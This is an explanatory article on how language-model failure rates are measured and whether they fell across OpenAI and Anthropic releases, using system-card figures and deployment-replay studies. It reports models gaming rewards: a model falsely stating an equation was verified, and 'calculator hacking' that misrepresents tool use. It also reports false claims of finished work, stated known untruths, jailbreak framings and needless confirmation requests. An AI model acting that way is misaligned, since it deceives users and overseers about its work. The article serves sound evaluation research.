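# Have language models' failure rates fallen from one release to the next?

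## What a failure rate measures and how a trend is calculated

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train these programs further to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks. The resulting models are useful, but they sometimes state falsehoods, help with things their developers tried to prevent, or cheat. A failure rate is the number of such failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. Developers and outside testers publish failure rates for most major releases, which now come every few months, so anyone can compare these rates to see whether they are falling. The comparison takes care, because two correct figures for the same model can differ by a factor of several hundred.

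Most of the figures come from system cards, the reports of safety and capability test results that developers publish with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. The developer usually designs the test, runs it and publishes the result, though both companies also bring in outside testers for part of the work.

### The four main failures

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. It gave three different titles, all wrong, and also got his birthday wrong.

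Harmful compliance is when a model gives disallowed help to a user who hasn't tried to get around its refusals. For example, a user asks outright for a letter threatening a former partner, and the model writes it.

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user might ask for a letter the model would otherwise refuse to write by calling it a prop in a play. Such framings still have some effect. Anthropic's reviewers found its newest model slightly more likely than an earlier one to voice an extremist persona when the request was framed as an academic or historical exercise.

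Reward hacking means satisfying the test or score of a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. For example, an agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions with tools) asked to repair a program until it passes its tests might instead write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The name comes from training, in which a model earns a numerical reward for output that a grader approves. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that models may learn to trick a fallible grader. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a real case similar to the program-repair example. The model GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to state that an equation had been computed and verified. A challenge revealed that the script had only assigned the known target value.

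### What goes into a rate

A failure rate depends on what counts as a failure, what counts as an opportunity to fail, where the prompts come from, and who grades the output. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

The number of failures depends on what the tester counts as a failure. In one scenario from Anthropic's test of openly harmful requests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for an injection, then described in detail how to make the injection safer. Anthropic counted responses like this as failures because it deliberately grades the test conservatively, though some people would consider this one a refusal with sensible health advice.

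Testers also have to decide how to count abstentions, responses in which the model says it does not know. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Wrong answers fell by 65% as a share of all questions, but by less than 30% as a share of the questions the model tried to answer (from about 76% to 54%).

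For longer answers the choice of denominator lies between claims and responses. A claim-level rate is the share of factual claims that contain an error. A response-level rate is the share of whole answers that contain at least one. If errors strike independently, with probability *e* per claim, then an answer of *k* claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ

If 2% of a model's claims are wrong and errors are independent, a 20-claim answer has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, chance of containing at least one error. If the next release halves the claim-level rate to 1% but writes answers twice as long, the response-level rate is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, which is still 33%. The developer can truthfully report half as many errors per claim, even though a reader is just as likely as before to get an answer with an error in it.

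OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it makes more claims per answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported a larger drop per response than per claim. The share of responses with a major error was 78% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for its predecessor, o3, while the claim-level error rate was 65% lower. These two drops aren't directly comparable, because the claim-level rate also includes minor errors.

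Real errors cluster, although it is convenient to assume they are independent. If 2% of claims are wrong and each answer makes 20 claims, the average answer contains 0.4 errors. The share of answers with an error could then be anywhere from 2%, if every claim in those answers is wrong, to 40%, if no answer has more than one error. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found extreme clustering in arithmetic word problems. On one problem template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

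The same formula, with steps in place of claims, is a common first estimate of agents' success on long tasks, but it can be too high or too low. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers ten models and 23,392 task attempts, reports that success fell faster with length than the formula predicts, from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. It suggests that an agent tends to persist in an error once it has made one. That can't fully explain the gap, because under the formula a task already fails at the first error. The error rate per step is probably higher in long tasks too. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a case where success was higher than the formula predicts. The model DeepSeek-R1 still got more than 10% of problems right at 130 reasoning operations, where independent errors would leave almost none. Testers therefore have to measure response-level and task-level rates directly.

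The choice of prompts can make the largest difference to a failure rate. OpenAI's older tests of disallowed content were close to saturation, meaning that nearly all models passed and the tests no longer separated them, so the company built a harder set from cases its existing models had handled badly. On this challenging-prompt set, GPT-5.5 produced unsafe output in 17.8% of harassment cases. For prompts broadly representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI replayed past conversations with the new model and estimated a rate of about 0.056% of conversation turns. The rate on the harder set is more than 300 times as high. A challenging-prompt set can show whether a known weakness is shrinking, but only an estimate based on everyday use indicates how often users will encounter it.

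At these volumes, another model usually grades the output. People who checked the model that graded GPT-5's factual errors agreed with it on 75% of claims, though OpenAI found on inspection that the grader tended to catch more real errors than they did. Disagreement on that scale matters most when failures are rare, because a few false alarms can then outnumber the real failures.

A failure rate also depends on which safeguards were on during the test. Safeguards are the classifiers, monitors and blocks that a developer places around a model, as distinct from the model's own behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both run their main harmful-request tests with the production safeguards off, so these rates describe the bare model more closely than the product.

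A failure rate also depends on whether the model is tested with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company puts ahead of every conversation. In Anthropic's test, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response to 5.33% of harmful requests without a system prompt and 0.47% with the one used on the claude.ai website. For Claude Opus 5, the release before it, the figures were 3.66% and 1.46%. So from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, the failure rate rose by nearly half without the system prompt and fell by two thirds with it. Because a model could score perfectly on this test by refusing everything, Anthropic also reports an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. For Fable 5.1, that was 0% without the system prompt and 0.34% with it.

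### Measures of change

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a model fails on 8% of prompts and that its replacement, a year later, fails on 2%. The rate has fallen by 6 percentage points. The relative reduction is 75%, because 6 is three quarters of 8. The fold change is 8 divided by 2, a fourfold fall. The halving time is the time in which the rate would fall by half if the measured pace continued:

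halving time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(old rate / new rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes a steady proportional decline. If the rate halves every *H* months, then after *t* months it equals the old rate times (½) to the power *t*/*H*, and solving for *H* gives the formula above. In the example, *H* is 12 × 0.693 / 1.386, or 6 months, so the rate falls from 8% to 4% after six months and to 2% after twelve.

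Relative measures can make a small change sound large. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content 40% more often than GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, or about 20 more cases in every 100,000.

Percentage points mislead in the opposite way when success is already high. A rise from 99% to 99.9% success is less than one point, but it cuts failures tenfold, from 10 in a thousand to 1. A rise from 50% to 59% is ten times larger in points but removes fewer than one failure in five. Kim and colleagues tested models on one set of problems where all of them scored above 99.9%. One model failed 0.0254% of the time and another 0.0614%, a 2.4-fold difference that an ordinary score table would round away. Such differences matter when models are used heavily. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can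 turn low-probability events into eventual certainties. For example, a failure with a 1 in 100,000 chance per use has a better than 99.99% chance of happening at least once in a million uses.

The halving time is useful for comparing releases that came out at different intervals, but a small change in the number of failures can change it a lot. For example, suppose two models released six months apart are each tested on 100 prompts. If the older model fails 5 times and the newer one 4, the halving time is about 19 months. If the newer one fails 3 times, it is about 8 months. If the newer one never fails, the formula has no usable answer. If the failure rate has risen, the result is negative, and its size without the minus sign is the doubling time.

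### Rare failures and small tests

A difference of one failure in 100 prompts could easily be due to chance, and a confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the measured rate. If the test were repeated many times and a 95% confidence interval calculated each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The usual formula is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of trials. For 5 failures in 100 it gives 0.7% to 9.3%. For 3 in 100 it gives −0.3% to 6.3%, and the lower end is impossible because a failure rate cannot be negative.

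Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that testers should stop using this formula on fewer than a few hundred data points. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a model never fails, the interval has zero width, as if the failure rate were known exactly. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives a range of 2.2% to 11.2% for 5 failures in 100 and 1.0% to 8.5% for 3 in 100. These ranges mostly overlap, so a halving time calculated from those two results would mean very little.

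If a model has no failures in *n* trials, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 2.996/*n*. With 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower rates. The rule is common in drug safety, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds a warning to the rule that also applies here: detecting no events does not show that there is no risk.

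The company Gray Swan, for instance, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful queries, and Anthropic reports that the attacker got useful information on none of them. This is a good result, but the attacker's true success rate on queries of that sort could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. The rate could also be different with more attempts or a stronger attacker.

Very low failure rates take very large tests to measure. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, and Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of that size with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes 10 million. Their method needs fewer runs because it makes use of the way failures clump. It samples inputs, notes which ones fail, samples more heavily from similar inputs, and then gives each failure a lower weight to correct for the oversampling.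 In the best case this cut the number of runs by a factor of 156. However, it worked on small models and on maths problems with a fixed template, and open conversation has no comparable list of things to vary.

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, but often they aren't. Anthropic's new test of influence operations has 160 conversations, ten for each of 16 scenarios. A model that fails one conversation in a scenario will probably fail several of the ten, so the test provides less information than 160 separate cases would. Intervals can be corrected for grouped questions, but Bowyer and colleagues found that on small tests even the corrected intervals missed their target coverage. Many scores have been published without any interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes error bars as noticeably absent from traditional question-and-answer tests.

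The simplest check is to run the test again. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), a study of models that report impossible problems as solved, first found two gaps between older and newer model versions. When the researchers repeated both comparisons about a day later, only one gap remained. They also ran the same 25 problems three times on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol. The intervals around the two models' first-run scores overlapped, but Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs.

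## Failure rates in ordinary use, estimated by replaying conversations

OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations to estimate that GPT-5.5 would produce harassing content in about 0.056% of turns, a method it calls deployment simulation. In June 2026 Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and compared its forecasts with what happened after release. OpenAI supplied the conversations, the models and the grader, but the paper is still the most direct evidence on whether ordinary users meet fewer failures than they used to, because it gives the failure rates of four successive ChatGPT models in real use.

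### How the replay works

Suppose that model Y is in use and OpenAI wants to know how its replacement, model X, will behave. The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and deletes the rest.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment built to resemble ChatGPT.
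3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader checks each reply for each known kind of failure. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After X's release, the same grader with the same instructions checks real conversations with X.

In the paper, r(X→Y) is the failure rate when model X answers conversations drawn from model Y's use, and r(X) is the failure rate when X is in real use. For example, r(5.4→5.2) is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations, and it is used to forecast r(5.4).

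The forecast can be wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The ratio of the two simulated rates measures the effect of using the older model's conversations. The ratio of r(5.4→5.4) to r(5.4) measures the effect of the environment. The two errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

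Models seldom classify replayed conversations as tests, which is another advantage over written tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, about the same rate as for real traffic.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine included lying about tool use and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

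### Real rates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4

For nine kinds of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues give the rate in real conversations for all four models. These are failures per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply by the model:

| Disallowed content | GPT-5 (Aug–Nov 2025) | GPT-5.1 (Nov–Dec 2025) | GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025–Jan 2026) | GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
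| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

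Six of the nine failure rates were higher for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5. Harassment roughly doubled, hate more than tripled, and sexual content involving minors rose about fivefold. The sum of the nine rates rose about 40%, from 195 to 274 per 100,000 turns, which is still less than 0.3% of turns. This sum counts a reply twice if the grader flagged it in two categories.

ChatGPT's combined rate of helping with violent and non-violent wrongdoing fell from 66.2 to 27.3 per 100,000 in the roughly seven months between the two releases, a halving time of about five and a half months. Over the same period, it produced more hateful and sexual content.

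Some of these changes probably have little to do with the models, because failure rates in real use also depend on what people ask for. OpenAI also updated system prompts during the period. In the median category, rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Only the largest changes between models exceeded the weekly variation. The apparent fall in self-harm failures was not large, and it rests on few cases. GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 per 100,000 is about 26 replies in a sample of roughly 700,000.

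Replaying conversations can help separate the effect of a new model from the effect of changes in what users ask. The failure rate for hate rose from 17.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 39.0 for GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 answered GPT-5.2's conversations, the rate was 25.1. If the simulation was accurate, the new model accounts for about a third of the rise, and a change in what users asked accounts for the rest. However, the simulated rate may be too low.

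For other failures, the paper gives real rates only for the last two models. Here they are with the forecast for GPT-5.4, again per 100,000 turns:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| States as fact something its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claims to have done the task when it has not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
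| Misstates or invents the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claims personal experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Encourages emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
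| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Most of these failures are forms of dishonesty, and they are much more common than disallowed content. The ten rates total about 970 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 1,170 for GPT-5.4. Most of the increase comes from false reports about tools, which more than tripled. Three rates declined, including needless requests for confirmation, which fell 61%.

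The real rates show no general decline between August 2025 and March 2026. Several failures became rarer, but a larger number became more common.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict if a failure would become more or less common. They compared it with the challenging-prompt sets OpenAI already used for launch decisions. Across three releases, 13 of the disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. Neither predicted the rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2.

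The gap of five cases comes largely from how the study counts ties. Three of the five concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the challenging prompts, so those prompts couldn't predict a rise or a fall. The study counts such ties as wrong. Without extremism, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. Only 4 of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the team worked out the forecasts for the earlier releases in retrospect.

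Even for GPT-5.4, the final forecasts came after the release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model came out, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until 21 April. That guards against fitting the forecasts to the results, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have made the final forecasts in time for the launch decision.

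The forecasts were often roughly right in size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

A forecast should also beat the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Overall, the simulation did not. The researchers scored each forecast with the binomial negative log-likelihood:

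−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the forecast rate and *K* is the number of failures in *N* real turns. A lower score means the forecast made the real count more probable. The simulation scored better than "no change" in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test showed no significant advantage (p-value = 0.66).

The simulation correctly predicted that false reports about tools would triple, while a forecast of "no change" would have been far off. But it predicted that GPT-5.4 would state known untruths half as often as GPT-5.2, and the rate rose. The effects of these two categories nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the simulation's remaining deficit against the "no change" forecast.

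The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. This makes it useful for warning of large changes, but a forecast of a small change could easily be an error of the method.

The simulation was also only modestly better than challenging prompts at forecasting GPT-5.4's actual rates. It was closer in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues had corrected a mistake in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result should not count as confirmatory.

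### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. A user might then believe the answer comes from a source the model looked up.

In GPT-5.1, it was more common than any other misbehaviour the study measured in any model. The rate fell sharply to 11.0 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2, then rose to 35.2 in GPT-5.4. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7, too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate too low by a factor of only about 3.

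The researchers attribute most of this error to the simulated environment. They suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, and they say they have since fixed this. They calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging, because software is easier to fix than a change in what users ask, but they have yet to show the result on a new release.

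The audit in step 3 has had one success, which also involved calculator hacking. When the team replayed conversations with GPT-5.1 after its release, the audit found the behaviour, so running it earlier could have alerted OpenAI before release. This is only one failure, and a common one, so it is weak evidence that the audit would catch others.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026 OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, made by replaying GPT-5.5 conversations. This time it compared two simulations, r(5.6 Sol→5.5) and r(5.5→5.5), so that any error common to both would cancel.

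On average, OpenAI expected about as much disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5. It forecast harassment in 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. The two statistically significant changes were the rise in sexual content mentioned earlier, to 0.07% of turns, and a fall in poor replies to people with mental-health problems, from 0.03% to 0.02%. For other failures, the model presented uncertain information as certain 10% less often and claimed to have finished work it hadn't about 30% less often. The system card also mentions an increase in fabricated facts, which OpenAI considers low-risk, partly because its grader is less precise for that category.

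OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and didn't correct for the number of categories, so about one in ten categories that haven't changed will still appear to have changed. One of these modest shifts could easily be chance.

GPT-5.6 Sol did no calculator hacking in the simulation. This result is less convincing because the previous published forecast of the same behaviour was far below the real rate. But OpenAI had changed the simulation considerably since then, and when it replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misbehaviour such as calculator hacking.

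Most of the drop in harassment, from 63.4 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol four months later, must come from a change in measurement. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast about 56 per 100,000 for that model, and with the new simulation it found no significant difference in harassment between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The rise in the mental health rate, from 5.2 per 100,000 in real use of GPT-5.4 to about 20 in the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, is no better as evidence of a trend.

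Because of the same changes to the simulation, OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use, so the series of comparable real-use rates currently ends with GPT-5.4. OpenAI says that making this check possible will be a priority for future system cards.

Results on ordinary use can also contradict results on hard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update to the ChatGPT models, describes simulated conversations in which a difficult user talks about self-harm. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe replies 9.9% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm in its online experiments, however, and said it would investigate the disparity.

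### What the replays leave out

The study covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and any use of the models through other companies' software. The rates also apply only to the Thinking models. In its August system card, OpenAI says it runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because those cover the vast majority of usage. Users of the faster models could see quite different failure rates.

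Each replay stops after one reply, so it misses failures that develop over several turns. If a new model tends to flatter people, for example, and they respond by asking for more, its second and third replies might be worse than its first. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, so this limitation may matter less than expected for ordinary chat.

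Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay, because a model that can edit files or send requests needs something to act on, and OpenAI can't run an untested model on live systems to find out whether it does damage. For coding tasks, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model that saw a real and a simulated run side by side picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI has since used such replays to forecast how its agents behave, most recently with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

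Replays also miss rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens at that rate would be missing from more than a third of samples of 200,000 messages.

The threshold is higher for failures of an unknown kind. The researchers assumed their audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. In 700,000 turns, a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, and the chance of fewer than ten appearances is about 0.5%. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4, which is evidence against new failures above that rate if the audit is as sensitive as the researchers assumed. This result provides little evidence about rarer failures, which could include the most serious.

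Checking forecasts against real use doesn't correct the grader's errors, because the same grader labels both. If it wrongly flags 30 harmless replies per 100,000 as harassment, the forecast and the measured rate will both be too high by that amount, and they could still agree perfectly. For some categories, the grader also needs to see the model's private reasoning. For example, it can tell that a model stated a known untruth only if that reasoning shows the model knew the statement was false.

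### Replays with public conversations

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their chats published. The researchers had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates in those replies with the rates in real use.

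Forecasts from WildChat were rough but informative. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which used three of the models, they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat conversations also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the models in the original conversations had never done it.

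Individual forecasts could be much further off. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to detect even a twofold improvement between releases. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories that they associate with agents, such as false reports about tools. This makes sense given how short many WildChat conversations are. In about two thirds of those sampled, the user wrote no more than two messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

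Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misbehaviour grew only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Public conversations, unlike private ones, allow the same test to be run on different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any reply with misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. The researchers are unsure whether this is because everyday chats reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults,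 or for some other reason. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the grader with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

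## Factual errors in developers' own tests

The grader in OpenAI's replays checked mainly for disallowed content and dishonesty. OpenAI tests for ordinary factual mistakes separately, because finding them requires a grader that checks each statement against outside sources. It has changed this test several times since early 2025, so the results form several short series that can't be combined into one.

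### Short questions with known answers

On PersonQA, one of OpenAI's tests of factual questions about people, the reasoning model o3 hallucinated 33% of the time. It came out in April 2025, and its rate was twice that of o1, released four months earlier. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*, o3 was also the most accurate of the three models compared (o1, o3 and o4-mini). It made more claims, so it produced more right answers and more wrong ones. This can happen when a model answers questions that its predecessor would have declined to answer. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the cause.

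A smaller rise followed an update to GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of GPT-5. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives a hallucination rate of 49% for the August 2025 version and 52% for the October version. Correct answers fell from 46% to 44%. More guessing can't account for this, because the model answered almost the same share of questions both times (95% and 96%). The share of its answers that were wrong rose from about 52% to 54%.

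An error rate of around 50% on hard quiz questions is weak evidence of the error rate in ordinary conversations, where many questions are easier and the model can often look things up.

### Prompts from ordinary conversations

OpenAI tested GPT-5 for factual errors on prompts that resemble what people type into ChatGPT, using a grading model with web access to check each reply. It reports that gpt-5-thinking's error rate per claim was 65% lower than o3's, and its share of responses with a major error was 78% lower.

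OpenAI published the same two measures for three successive models in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2. The results are in charts, and the news site Aigazine gives these values for them:

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

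On these figures, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, and GPT-5.2 did better than either. Aigazine describes the improvement as a drop of roughly 30 to 40%. That is about right for the share of responses with a major error if GPT-5.2 is compared with GPT-5.1, which had an unusually high rate. Compared with GPT-5, GPT-5.2's share of false claims was 27% lower and its share of responses with a major error was 21% lower.

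OpenAI wrote more cautiously that GPT-5.2 Thinking performed "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. That seems the safer reading, because the claim-level rates differ by a few tenths of a percentage point and the grader's mistakes may not affect all three models equally.

OpenAI also reported that, with web browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five topics: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events.

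### A halving time that did not last

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, 113 days later. The claim-level error rate fell by 65%, so the new rate was 0.35 times the old one:

halving time = 113 × ln 2 / ln(1 / 0.35) ≈ 75 days

If that pace had continued, GPT-5.1, released 97 days after GPT-5, would have had a rate of about 0.45%. Its measured rate was 1.5%, more than three times as high.

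The same calculation for each pair of releases gives very different answers:

| Releases | Days apart | Claim-level rate | Response-level rate |
|---|---:|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | halves in 75 days | halves in 52 days |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 97 | doubles in 217 days | doubles in 360 days |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 29 | halves in 32 days | halves in 48 days |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 126 | halves in 274 days | halves in 380 days |

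The estimated time for errors to halve is one month if measured from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but nine months or a year if measured from GPT-5, which came out four months before GPT-5.2. Rounding alone puts the claim-level halving time from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 anywhere between about 200 and 410 days, because a published 1.1% could be anything from 1.05% to 1.15%, and a published 0.8% anything from 0.75% to 0.85%.

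The rate of factual errors fell a lot from o3 to GPT-5, but the next two releases gave no sign of a steady decline at that speed.

### Conversations in which users found errors

OpenAI's later tests use conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI removes identifying details, has the new model respond, and checks whether the response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged.

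Factual errors fell with each of three successive releases in 2026, but by different amounts. GPT-5.5's answers contained an error 3% less often than GPT-5.4's. OpenAI then found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was also significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

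Astra's advantage was greatest at the lowest settings for reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before it answers. People who already let the model think for a long time can therefore expect a smaller improvement than those who use it for quick replies. Larger models also tended to make fewer factual errors than smaller ones in the GPT-5.6 tests, so switching to a newer but smaller model won't necessarily produce more accurate answers.

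Because OpenAI chose these conversations for their errors, the test can favour a new model over the one that made the errors. Suppose two equally accurate models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, but only 50 of those questions are the same. On a test made from the 100 questions the older model got wrong, the older model would fail every question and the newer one only half. In practice, the older model's answers vary from one run to the next, so it would get some of the questions right on a second attempt, but it would still be at a disadvantage.

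The bias is probably largest for the second measure, since a model is likely to repeat its own mistakes more often than another model's. It would be small when both models being compared are newer than the flagged conversations. OpenAI says only that the conversations came from users of its prior models, so the size of the bias in each comparison is unclear.

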